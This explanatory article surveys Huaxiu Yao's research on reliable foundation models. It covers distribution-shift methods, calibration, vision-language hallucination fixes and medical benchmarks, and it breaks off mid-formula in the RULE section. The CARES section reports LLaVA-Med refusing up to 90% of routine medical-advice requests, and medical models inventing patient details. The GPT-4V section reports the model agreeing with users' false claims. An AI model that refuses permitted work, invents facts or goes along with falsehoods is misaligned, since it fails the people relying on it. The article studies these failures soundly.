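# Huaxiu Yao's research on reliable and responsible foundation models

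## From changing data to reliable and responsible models, 2022 to 2024

Huaxiu Yao is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC), where he runs the AIMING lab. According to his UNC computer science department profile, he earned his doctorate at Pennsylvania State University in 2021 and was a postdoctoral scholar at Stanford with the computer scientist Chelsea Finn before moving to UNC. He studies the reliability of machine learning, particularly whether a model that performs well on the data at hand will still perform well when the data or the task changes. Almost all of this work is collaborative, and some of the papers have dozens of authors, so only a few texts can be read as his views alone.

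A machine learning model is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs fit a collection of examples. In the simplest setting, each example has a label, such as "heron" for a photograph or "tumour" for a scan, and the model learns to predict it. Textbook theory assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so training examples and later ones all come from the same source in the same proportions. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, which violates that assumption. Yao's early papers deal with two forms of it. In a subpopulation shift, the groups stay the same but their proportions change. For example, a kind of patient who was rare in the training records may be common in the clinic. In a domain shift, the new data come from a source that was not in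 the training data, such as another hospital.

Yao summarized his Stanford work in a talk called "Embracing Change". The abstract in *Dr. Huaxiu Yao* (2023), the University of Central Florida's notice for April 13, gave the goal as models that are "unbiased, widely generalizable, and easily adaptable". To make models unbiased, he used a data-mixing technique for subpopulation shifts. To make them generalizable, he used known relations between domains to cope with new ones. Adaptable models would learn new tasks quickly, and in the version he gave for the University of Minnesota's *CS&E Colloquium*, these were tasks with few labelled examples. In the Florida version, he also promised to adapt models "continuously", an early sign of the interest in continual adaptation that dominates his later work on agents.

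Yao made his most direct first-person statement in *Towards Reliable Learning in the Wild* (2024), which accompanied his talk in AAAI's *New Faculty Highlights (NFH-24)* (2024), a series of half-hour talks in which new professors survey their research to date. He wrote that systems for fields such as medical imaging and drug discovery should relax the i.i.d. assumption and stop concentrating on a single environment or task. He gave the example of a hospital, where a whole engineering team has to refresh the models, reduce racial bias between groups of patients, and adapt everything again for the next hospital, which may have few records. Yao wanted to automate that team's work. He ended by saying he believed such systems "can be deployed everywhere with strong reliability", a much stronger claim than the results of the period could support.

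### LISA

The data-mixing technique is LISA, short for Learning Invariant Predictors with Selective Augmentation. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022) used it to address spurious correlations, which are patterns that hold in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. A standard test is Waterbirds, an image dataset where the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can score well by using the background but then fail on a duck in a field.

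Earlier methods mostly added a penalty to the training objective, pushing the model toward internal representations or predictions that stay the same across environments. Yao and colleagues pointed out that these penalties helped on some datasets and hurt on others. They changed the data instead, starting from mixup, an existing technique that blends two training examples $i$ and $j$:

$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

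Here $x$ is the image as a list of numbers and $y$ is the label as a vector, say (1, 0) for a waterbird and (0, 1) for a landbird. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta distribution. Plain mixup mixes any two examples, while LISA restricts the choice of pairs by one of two rules.

Under the intra-label rule, the two images share a label but come from different domains. For example, blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land at $\lambda = 0.7$ gives a background that is 70% water and 30% land, but the label is still (1, 0) because both images had it. Two landbirds on the same backgrounds give the same kind of blend with the label (0, 1), so the background no longer predicts the label. Under the intra-domain rule, the images share a domain but have different labels. Blending a waterbird on water with a landbird on water gives an all-water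 background and the label (0.7, 0.3), which only the birds can account for. The rule for each training batch is chosen at random with probability $p_{\text{sel}}$, which Yao and colleagues set to 0.5 for Waterbirds.

They judged the result by worst-group accuracy. For Waterbirds, this means sorting the test images into four groups, one for each kind of bird on each background, and reporting the lowest group accuracy. Ordinary training reached 97.0% on average and 63.7% in the worst group. LISA raised worst-group accuracy to 89.2% but lowered the average to 91.8%. The table gives worst-group accuracy on all four subpopulation tests and compares LISA with two older methods, upweighting, which counts examples from small groups more heavily, and GroupDRO, which trains the model to reduce the largest group error.

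| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | GroupDRO | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digits, misleading colours) | 0.0% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA (faces, misleading hair colour) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments, eight identity groups) | 56.0% | 69.2% | 70.0% | 72.6% |

Simpler methods achieve most of LISA's gain over ordinary training. GroupDRO does slightly better than LISA on Waterbirds, and plain mixup with upweighting comes within two points of it on the digits and the faces. The choice of pairs does matter, however, since mixing without selection or upweighting worsened performance on Waterbirds (56.2%). Yao and colleagues also tested whether the trained models still encoded the background, by fitting a second, simple model to predict the domain from the first model's outputs. On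 Waterbirds, its predictions were correct 95.0% of the time after ordinary training and 90.3% after LISA, so the outputs still contained information about the background, even though it did less harm.

They supported the experiments with a theorem about a simplified setting with two labels and two domains, in which each group's data follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean. The true difference between the labels, $\Delta$, is the same in both domains. The difference in the pooled data, $\tilde{\Delta}$, also includes differences between the domains, because the groups are unequal in size. When the spurious correlation is strong enough that $\Delta$ and $\tilde{\Delta}$ point in sufficiently different directions, LISA has a smaller worst-group error than ordinary training or plain mixup, given enough data. The proof covers linear classifiers, so it explains why the method could work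 but doesn't show how large neural networks behave.

Domain shifts, the case closest to Yao's hospital example, proved harder. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, LISA raised accuracy at an unseen hospital from 70.3% to 77.1%, but results varied by more than six points either way between training runs. Gains on the other four domain-shift datasets were between one and about three points. In one experiment, the researchers made the test backgrounds progressively less like the training backgrounds. LISA's advantage over ordinary training grew from about one point to about four, but when the backgrounds differed most, its worst-group accuracy was 37.5%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers.

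LISA also needs pairs of examples with the same label, and Yao and colleagues named generative modelling as a field where such pairs are hard to find. A system that writes paragraphs does not sort its inputs into classes such as waterbirds and landbirds. When Yao turned to generative systems, he continued to work on spurious cues but needed other methods.

### The move to foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which produce text, are the best-known kind. Vision-language models take images and text as input and answer in text. When Yao joined UNC, the UNC School of Data Science and Society described his research as building "reliable and responsible large-scale AI models, also known as foundation models". His Stanford biography in the Minnesota notice had not mentioned foundation models,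 though he was already doing related work. On his homepage, Yao lists himself as lead organizer of a 2022 workshop on pre-training, the first and broadest stage of building such models, and as one of 50 co-authors on *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2023). In autumn 2023 he began teaching a UNC course called Reliable Machine Learning.

On May 11, 2024, the machine learning conference ICLR hosted a workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models. Yao is listed first among its nine organizers and calls himself the lead organizer. The call for papers began with a list of unreliable behaviours, the first of which was susceptibility to spurious features, the Waterbirds problem. The list also included sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, lack of self-consistency, and hallucination, which is output presented as fact but unsupported by the input or the world. Other topics went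 well beyond Yao's earlier subjects, and included how to predict the consequences of misuse and how to align models with "potentially superhuman capabilities" to human values. Because the call was issued by nine people and invited work from other researchers, it is weak evidence of his own opinions.

For a language model, reliability can mean calibration, the match between how confident the model is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. A hospital or a law firm could use these confidence scores to decide which answers to pass to a human expert. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), led by Katherine Tian and Eric Mitchell, investigates how to get such scores from commercial chatbots. Yao is sixth of its eight authors.

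The difficulty came from the final stage of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to score outputs in their place, and further training pushes the language model toward high scores. (Preference optimization trains a model to favour the better answer in such pairs. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does this without a separate reward model.) RLHF rewards the preferred answer but does not require the model's internal probabilities to match how often each answer is correct. Tian and colleagues confirmed on Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of these probabilities.

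They proposed asking the model to state its own confidence. They put about 2,800 short factual questions to five models: ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and a chat version of Llama 2. The questions came from a trivia collection, a set of science exams and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. As a baseline, they put each question to the model ten times and took the share of the most common answer as its confidence. They compared this with telling the model to write down its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. In some versions, the model had to offer two or four guesses, each with a probability. This idea came from the finding in psychology that considering the opposite makes people less overconfident.

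They measured the outcome mainly by expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. A perfect score is zero. Asking for a probability often cut the error by about half. For ChatGPT on trivia, it fell from 0.140 to 0.068 with one guess. On the science questions, one guess barely helped (0.256 to 0.234), but four guesses cut the error to 0.065. On TruthfulQA, four guesses reduced it from 0.451 to 0.203, which still leaves a wide gap between confidence and accuracy. The older Claude model was no better calibrated on TruthfulQA when it stated its confidence in a single guess, and the results for Llama 2 were mixed.

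A lower calibration error also does not guarantee that confidence scores are useful. As Tian and colleagues note, a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always reports 50% confidence has a perfect score. Sending doubtful answers to an expert requires confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. On that measure, ChatGPT hardly changed on the science questions, scoring 0.752 with repeated sampling and 0.763 with four stated guesses (higher is better). The tests covered only short factual answers, and developers have since replaced all five models. The large survey that Yao later joined still devotes a subsection to stated confidence, which it calls "verbalized uncertainty".

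### Definitions and scope in the survey

That survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, gives the fullest definitions of "reliable" and "responsible". Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) define reliability as a model's capacity to perform its intended functions "accurately, consistently, and robustly", especially under difficult conditions such as distribution shift. They define responsibility as the alignment of a model's behaviour with ethical principles and societal values, in which they include fairness, privacy, security and transparency. The survey covers literature up to May 2025. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025, and the public preprint followed in February 2026.

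It is hard to say how much of this is Yao's. The survey has 52 authors. Xinyu Yang of Carnegie Mellon University is its project leader and corresponding author, and Yao is listed last, as one of 22 people in an advisory role. Six of the nine organizers of the 2024 workshop, including Yao, are among the authors, and the survey shares the workshop's name. The definitions belong to the group, but it seems fair to infer that Yao helped bring the workshop's framing to the survey.

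Yang and colleagues divide the field into nine dimensions: bias and fairness, alignment (fitting a model's behaviour to human values), security, privacy, hallucination, uncertainty, distribution shift, explainability, and the detection of AI-generated content. Distribution shift, once Yao's whole programme, is now one of nine chapters, though a later passage connects it with hallucination. That chapter presents data augmentation, the family of methods that includes LISA, as one of five ways to improve generalization. It also covers ways to adapt a model to a new domain, including retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant documents before it answers.

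For fairness the survey offers a formula that resembles worst-group accuracy and differs from it in an important way. Let $f$ be the model, $S$ a function that scores its responses, and $X_A$ and $X_B$ prompts that concern two social groups. The model is fair between the groups, by this measure, when the average scores are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[S(f(X_A))] = \mathbb{E}\,[S(f(X_B))]$$

A model that serves both groups equally badly passes this test but would fail a test of worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues present the equation as one of several possible definitions.

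They apply the nine dimensions to four classes of model, grouped by input and output. Large language models turn text into text. Multimodal large language models turn several kinds of input into text, and the survey concentrates on those that take images and text, the vision-language models in Yao's later papers. The other two classes generate images and video. Agents, which are systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, are not a separate class.

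Yang and colleagues also consider only the uses that developers intended for their models, leaving deliberate misuse, such as disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks, to a separate literature. This scope is narrower than that of the 2024 workshop, which explicitly included questions about misuse. The distinction is hard to maintain, since the security chapter covers attacks on models and defences against them at length. Still, the choice fits Yao's work before the survey. In the hospital example from his 2024 talk, models fail because the patients change, with no adversary involved.

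### Regulation and advanced AI

No public statement by Yao himself on regulation, catastrophic risk or AI timelines has come to light, but some group texts on these subjects carry his name. He was one of twelve organizers of the second workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models, held in 2025 at ICML, another machine learning conference. The workshop's introduction described models that "advance toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) or even superintelligence (ASI)", and governance was one of its headings. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) went further into policy. It reviewed AI laws and company policies around the world, criticized their definitions of trustworthiness as fragmented and sometimes conflicting, and proposed common guidelines as a starting point for developers and regulators. It also discussed the governance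 of advanced AI risks. The paper has 66 authors and Yao is not one of its leaders, so it is weak evidence of his own views on these subjects.

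## Hallucination in models that read images, 2023 to 2025

Between October 2023 and May 2024, Yao and his co-authors released four papers on hallucination in vision-language models. Yiyang Zhou is a first author of all four, three of them jointly with Chenhang Cui. Both were remote interns at UNC when the work began. Yao is listed last on all four, the usual place for the senior researcher.

### Why the group worked on images

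A typical vision-language model connects an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, to a language model through a small module. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately, then train them together on pairs of images and texts. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) state that this joining is imperfect, and that a model can hallucinate even when its language model is factual and its encoder has captured enough of the picture. They add that the language model can override the image because it tends to follow common sense or stereotypes from its training text. If knives and forks usually appear together, for example, the model may report a fork when the picture shows only a knife.

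Errors about pictures are also easy to check, which may be another reason to study them, though none of the four papers gives it as a motive. Anyone can look for the fork, and a program can compare a caption with a list of labelled objects, whereas checking a claim about history or law takes outside sources. The subject also continues Yao's earlier work on spurious correlations, because a model that infers a fork from a knife makes the same kind of mistake as one that infers a waterbird from water.

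The survey Yao later joined connects hallucination with distribution shift. Yang and colleagues argue that a model often fails to recognize unfamiliar data, so it answers confidently from prior knowledge that may not apply. They add that when developers keep training an image-reading model on new images and texts, changes in the data can make it forget earlier links between words and visual features. The text and the picture then no longer match, and hallucination gets worse. They propose continual learning, which aims to preserve old knowledge while a model takes in new data. The argument is plausible, but it is a short synthesis of other people's results with no new experiment. It cites the group's first hallucination paper, which supports a link between hallucination and uncertainty but did not follow a model through successive rounds of new data.

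### LURE

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) introduced LURE, a separate model that corrects a vision-language model's descriptions, and linked invented objects to three factors.

The first is co-occurrence. To score a pair of objects, the researchers divide the number of training descriptions that mention both by the sum of the counts for each object. If 100 descriptions mention a knife, 80 mention a fork and 60 mention both, the score is 60/(100 + 80), or about 0.33. Captions with invented objects had higher total scores. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the formula as printed adds up scores only for invented objects, so a caption with no invented objects automatically gets a total of zero.

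The other two factors are uncertainty and position:

$$\text{uncertainty} = -\log p(o \mid \text{image, prompt, earlier words}), \qquad \text{position} = \frac{\text{index of } o}{\text{length of description}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word for object $o$ when writing it. The uncertainty is 0.11 for an object written with probability 0.9 and 2.30 for one written with probability 0.1. Invented objects tended to have high uncertainty and to appear toward the end of descriptions. The researchers suggest that a description starts out accurate and that each mistake then becomes context for the next words.

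To train the reviser, they took 5,000 images with correct descriptions and had GPT-3.5 add to each description objects likely to appear in such a scene. They then replaced uncertain objects, and objects late in the text, with a placeholder meaning "I don't know". A vision-language model, usually MiniGPT-4, was trained to recover the correct description from the altered one, using the image. After training, the original model describes a picture, a program replaces the uncertain and late objects with placeholders, and the reviser fills in or deletes the placeholders.

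They measured the result with CHAIR, an older metric that compares the objects in a caption with those labelled in the image. It gives the share of captions with at least one invented object and the share of all mentioned objects that are invented. LURE lowered both rates on all six models tested. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 26.8% to 19.7% for MiniGPT-4, from 54.0% to 27.1% for LLaVA, and from 71.2% to 18.8% for mPLUG-Owl. Human judges also ranked LURE's descriptions best on average for every model, though its lead on LLaMA-Adapter was tiny (2.08 against 2.10).

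Extra data alone does not explain the gain, since fine-tuning MiniGPT-4 itself on the reviser's training set raised its caption rate to 31.0%. The three factors explain only part of the improvement. Leaving out any one gave rates between 21.2% and 22.6%, still well below the original 26.8%. CHAIR covered only 80 kinds of object here, and it doesn't penalize a caption for leaving things out.

### What misled GPT-4V

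In November 2023 the group studied GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model that could read images. In *Holistic Analysis of Hallucination in GPT-4V(ision)*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2023) collected 190 failures and 131 successes and sorted them by cause. Because they built the set around known failures, its accuracies can be used to compare conditions but not to estimate how often GPT-4V fails in general.

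GPT-4V answered 95.2% of questions about Western images correctly, but only about a quarter of those about images from other regions. It read English text in pictures far better than Chinese, Japanese or Arabic. Prior knowledge misled it even more. It scored 90.6% on pictures that agreed with well-known facts, but 9.4% on pictures that contradicted them. For example, it described Saturn when shown a diagram of the solar system with Saturn removed.

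When a user made a false claim about the picture, GPT-4V's answers mostly agreed with it, and accuracy fell from 96.2% to 12.1%. Placing several similar images side by side reduced accuracy from 92.6% to 14.8%. Telling the model that its answer was wrong and asking it to try again reduced hallucinations by 16.56%, while asking it to reason step by step hardly helped. Cui and colleagues suggested that distribution shift might cause the regional, language and factual errors, but they could not test this without access to OpenAI's training data.

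### POVID and the DPO loss

LURE leaves the original model unchanged. The group's next method, POVID, trains the model itself through direct preference optimization (DPO). Two of DPO's inventors, Rafael Rafailov and Chelsea Finn, are co-authors. For a prompt $x$, which includes the image, let $y_w$ be the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. The DPO loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

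The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of an answer under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy made before training. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The factor $\alpha$ sets how strongly changes in probability count, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

Take an invented pair for a photo of a dog alone on a sofa. The better answer is "A dog is asleep on the sofa" and the worse is "A dog and a cat are asleep on the sofa". Suppose the frozen copy gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04. (Real answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training, the better answer has risen to 0.03 and the worse has fallen to 0.02. With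 $\alpha = 1$:

$$\log\frac{0.03}{0.02} - \log\frac{0.02}{0.04} = 0.405 + 0.693 = 1.099, \qquad -\log \sigma(1.099) = -\log 0.75 = 0.288$$

The loss has dropped because the better answer has become more likely relative to the worse one. It would drop by the same amount if both answers became less likely, say to 0.015 and 0.01, because the ratio of the better answer's probability to the worse one's would still have tripled. DPO can therefore make a correct answer less likely, a side effect that several later studies observed.

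The quality of the answer pairs determines what the model learns. Earlier methods often compared two model-written answers, and both answers could be wrong. In POVID, the better answer is always an existing reference answer, and only the worse one is artificial. The 17,000 reference answers come from LLaVA's training data. The researchers made the worse answers in two ways.

One method was to have GPT-4V insert plausible errors into the correct answer. In captions, it added objects that often appear together, changed the relationships between objects, or altered attributes such as colour. In reasoning tasks, it corrupted the steps and, where necessary, the conclusion.

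The other method adds noise to the image during training to draw out the model's own errors. At each position, the model is given the noisy image and the correct answer so far, and its most likely next word is added to the worse answer. With a moderately noisy picture of a knife and a plate, the model rated "fork" more likely than "plate" after the words "knife and". Too much noise made "pixel" the most likely word, so the amount must be chosen carefully. The final loss subtracts a term for each kind of worse answer.

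On the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, POVID cut the share of captions that mentioned an invented object from 66.8% to 31.8%. Training with GPT-4V's errors alone lowered it to 39.6%, and training with the noisy images alone lowered it to 50.4%. Gains on other tests were smaller. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, accuracy rose from 85.9% to 86.9%.

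### CSR

The fourth paper did away with answers written by another model. In Calibrated Self-Rewarding (CSR), the model writes both answers in each pair and helps to score them. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, score each sentence $s$ by:

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1 - \lambda) R_T(s)$$

$R_T$ is the probability the model gave to the sentence, found by multiplying the probabilities of its words. Used alone, it would favor fluent sentences even if they didn't match the picture. $R_I$ comes from CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches a picture. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the method relies heavily on CLIP despite its name. In the published formulas, the image score can reach 100 and the probability can reach 1, but the reported rewards are near 0.5, so the code presumably rescales the scores.

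The model proposes several candidates for each sentence, keeps those with the highest and lowest scores, and continues from both until it has complete answers. The answers with the highest and lowest total scores form a preference pair, with the highest as the preferred answer. After DPO on about 13,000 prompts, the updated model writes new answers to the same prompts and also serves as the frozen copy for the next round. The main experiments used three rounds, and the paper also gives results for two more.

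| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters) | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that are invented | Average score, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 14.9% | 66.6 |
| Round 1 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 71.0 |
| Round 2 | 23.0% | 6.1% | 71.7 |
| Round 3 | 21.0% | 6.0% | 72.1 |
| Round 4 | 19.0% | 5.9% | 72.2 |
| Round 5 | 18.3% | 5.4% | 72.4 |

The average puts every test on a 100-point scale where higher is better. The caption rate fell 27.8 points over three rounds, with 22.2 of those points coming in the first. The captions became only about 6% shorter, so brevity explains little of the improvement. A 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 improved less, from 48.3% to 28.0% after three rounds, and then stalled.

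The image check matters within CSR. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the caption hallucination rate after three rounds was 40.8%, nearly twice the figure at 0.9. A simpler baseline, in which LLaVA judged which of its own two answers was better, reached 24.0% without CLIP, though. But it scored 61.2 on a test of open-ended questions about images, below the original model's 63.4, while CSR scored 71.1.

### The on-policy objection

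In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Microsoft Research Asia challenge the use of outside answers. They argue that DPO depends on on-policy data, meaning answers that the model itself would write with reasonable probability.

Part of Yang, Luo and colleagues' argument is that DPO can never teach a model a better answer that it would almost never write. Strictly, this holds only if the answer's probability is zero, which language models do not normally assign. Their measurements support a weaker claim, since ordinary DPO barely changed the probabilities of 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. DPO trains the model toward high reward but penalizes distance from the frozen copy, and that distance grows without limit as the model gives weight to an answer whose probability under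 the copy approaches zero. The loss can also become small while the better answer is still very unlikely. Suppose training raises that answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion and leaves the worse answer unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$ the ratio is 1,000 and the loss falls to 0.001, so further training changes little, even though the model will still practically never give the answer.

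Their criticism of POVID concerns the worse answers, which contain errors inserted by GPT-4V. Teaching LLaVA to avoid those errors need not reduce the ones it makes by itself. POVID's reference answers may well be on-policy, because they come from LLaVA's own training data. When Yang, Luo and colleagues retested the released POVID model on AMBER, a benchmark with detailed object labels, 34.3% of its responses contained a hallucination, compared with 34.7% for the original LLaVA-1.5. On another object test, the rate fell from 55.7% to 50.7%. These gains are far smaller than the halving that POVID's developers reported. The criticism does not account for the noisy-image half of POVID, which uses the model's own predictions, but the retest covered the finished model, so its results count against the whole method.

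Corrections from another model can still help. Yang, Luo and colleagues had GPT-4V correct LLaVA's answers with as few changes as possible. Before starting DPO, they fine-tuned LLaVA on the corrected answers so that it was more likely to produce them. The AMBER rate fell to 11.6%, compared with 22.6% without the fine-tuning. How likely the model is to produce an answer seems to matter more than who wrote it.

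CSR addresses much of this objection because the model in training generates both answers in each pair, and generates new ones every round. Zhou, Fan and colleagues, who developed CSR, had raised a similar objection eight months earlier. In a small test with 500 samples, they had GPT-4 turn preferred answers into worse ones and found that LLaVA gave these much lower probabilities than its own poor answers. They concluded that errors introduced by another model are too easy to distinguish from good answers to teach LLaVA much. However, they measured only probabilities and did not train a model on each kind of answer to compare the results.

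Yang, Luo and colleagues also point out that when a method uses only the model's own answers, the same hallucination can appear in both the preferred and the rejected answer. They did not test CSR, but it seems to have the same weakness. If every candidate mentions a cat that isn't there, the preferred answer will too. CLIP can lower the score of such a sentence but cannot supply the correct one. LLaVA-1.5 also uses CLIP's image encoder, so CLIP's score could miss the same details that the model misses. After five rounds of CSR, nearly one caption in five still contained an invented object.

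### Rates and methods in 2026

Researchers have continued to study training signals that models generate themselves. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) describes later methods that use as the reward either a model's confidence or its verification of its own solutions. *SARGO* (2026), released in November, applies on-policy self-guidance to visual hallucination.

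Other researchers now work on the model's internal representations. In *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) found that small disturbances to an image, such as masking parts of it, can considerably change the model's internal representation of it, and that hallucination rises with this instability. They trained models to keep the representation stable and then to match it with the text. On the AMBER benchmark, the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.8% to 4.2% for LLaVA-1.5, the model Yao's group had used, and from 5.9% to 2.9% for the much newer Qwen3-VL-8B. Before this training, the newer model did only moderately better than LLaVA-1.5.

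*Dynamic Alignment Compensation for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no training and corrects abrupt changes in the model's internal state while it generates text. The method reduced LLaVA-1.5's share of captions with an invented object from 47.6% to 28.2%, a higher rate than CSR reported. It also reduced the share of real objects that the captions mentioned from 80.6% to 72.0%. The GPT-4V corrections similarly reduced the share of real objects covered on AMBER from 51.6% to 47.9%, so some of the progress on hallucination comes from describing less of the image.

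Hallucination rates are hard to compare between papers because caption length and test conditions differ, so comparisons within one paper are safer. LLaVA-1.5 without further training had a caption rate of 66.8% in the POVID paper and 48.8% in the CSR paper. Qwen-VL-Chat had a rate of 48.2% in the POVID paper but 6.8% in the tests by Yu and colleagues, where its captions averaged under 18 words. The 2026 results also come from small open models, so they do not show how often the largest commercial systems invent objects.

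## Testing fairness, safety and factual accuracy, 2024 to 2025

Yao also contributed to evaluations that test the same models for several kinds of failure. He co-authored HELM, the 2023 evaluation of language models, and *VHELM* (2024), which scored 22 vision-language models on nine aspects, including bias, fairness, toxicity and safety. In one VHELM test, models are asked whether a person is a dentist or a dental hygienist when the picture doesn't show which. Claude 3 Opus answered correctly 58.7% of the time, and the faster Claude 3 Haiku only 8%.

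### CARES

Yao's group and colleagues at Monash University took the same broad approach to medicine. In *CARES* (2024), Xia, Chen and colleagues, with Yao as last author, tested vision-language models on factual accuracy (including how well a model estimates its own uncertainty), fairness between groups of patients, safety, privacy, and robustness to damaged or unfamiliar images.

CARES has about 18,000 images and, by the researchers' count, 41,000 questions, though the counts in their list of datasets add up to about 44,000. The images come from seven existing datasets and cover 27 parts of the body and 16 image types, such as X-rays and CT scans. Four datasets have yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. For the other three, GPT-4 turned written reports and descriptions into open-ended questions and later graded the models' answers. Average accuracy therefore combines the share of correct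 choices with GPT-4's grades.

The researchers tested four open medical models and two general ones, each with about seven billion parameters. In the table, "confidently wrong" is the share of answers that were wrong even though the model's output expressed certainty. Routine requests were to describe an image, write a report or give medical advice. The racial gap is the largest difference in accuracy between any two racial groups on one set of chest X-rays.

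| Model | Average accuracy | Confidently wrong | Refused routine requests | Racial gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 40.4% | 38.3% | 59% | 7.4 |
| MedVInT (medical) | 39.3% | 52.9% | 0% | 3.1 |
| Med-Flamingo (medical) | 29.0% | 59.1% | 0% | 5.8 |
| RadFM (medical) | 27.5% | 58.5% | 1% | 26.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat (general) | 33.8% | 39.6% | 3% | 4.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 (general) | 32.3% | 44.7% | 4% | 10.4 |

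Every model was confidently wrong on more than a third of the questions in that test. (The paper gives an average of 17.0% for Qwen-VL-Chat, but the model's four figures average 39.6%.) Accuracy was lower on less common body parts, such as the mouth and foot, probably because the training data contained few examples of them. Some of the better scores may have been achieved without using the image. On yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from the IU-Xray dataset, MedVInT scored 73.3% and RadFM 26.7%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if one model always answered no and the other always answered yes.

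Differences between patient groups varied by dataset. On the other set of chest X-rays, LLaVA-Med's accuracy fell from 52.7% for patients in their thirties to 44.4% for those in their nineties, and RadFM scored 49.9% for Hispanic patients but 23.2% for Asian patients. Men's and women's scores differed by about a point or less on chest and eye images. The gaps were larger on skin images and heart scans, but those figures are doubtful. Med-Flamingo's accuracy on the heart scans is reported as 61.9% overall, 32.5% for men and 36.0% for women, which can't all be right for the same questions. The largest age gap, 45.7 points, is also from the heart scans, between children under ten and patients in their eighties. Nearly all the scores for these two groups are multiples of one-seventh or one-fifth, so each group may contain only a handful of patients.

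A model can have a small gap between groups and still perform poorly for all of them. MedVInT had the smallest racial gap, but its highest score for any racial group was 31.3%, below LLaVA-Med's lowest score of 40.9%. The survey's fairness formula can also rate a model as fair when it performs poorly for every group. CARES also reports worst-group accuracy, the measure Yao used for LISA, but only for men and women.

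LLaVA-Med was the only model that refused often. It declined up to 90% of requests for ordinary medical advice but only 35% of requests for deliberately incorrect treatment advice, such as the wrong medication. The other five models refused fewer than 7% of requests for incorrect advice. A program counted refusals by looking for words such as "sorry", so it may have missed some. When asked for a patient's social security number or marital status, the medical models almost always answered, usually with invented details.

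For the robustness test, the researchers added heavy noise to images and told the models they could say "I don't know". LLaVA-Med's accuracy on the IU-Xray questions fell from 66.6% to 57.3%, yet it declined only 6% of them, and the other medical models almost never declined. MedVInT and RadFM, which the researchers describe as trained on radiology data, also answered nearly every question about photographs of the eye. These tests involve distribution shift, which Yao's early papers also studied.

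All six models are now old, and the benchmark included no large commercial system. In the group's next paper, LLaVA-Med-1.5, the successor to LLaVA-Med, answered 75.5% of the IU-Xray questions correctly. These are presumably the same questions as in CARES, because three of the older models have the same IU-Xray scores in both papers.

### RULE and its successors

In *RULE* (2024), Xia, Zhu and colleagues tried to correct factual errors with retrieval-augmented generation. They trained a search model to find existing medical reports that match a new image. The vision-language model then receives the image, the question and the $k$ best-matching reports. It may lack the relevant facts if it gets too few reports, or pick up irrelevant or wrong ones if it gets too many.

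RULE chooses $k$ with a statistical test. For each candidate value, the researchers measure the model's error rate on $n$ questions with known answers. They also set a maximum acceptable error rate, $\alpha$, and an acceptable chance, $\delta$, that the guarantee will fail. The test asks how surprising the measured error rate would be if the true rate were above $\alpha$. One of its two formulas is:

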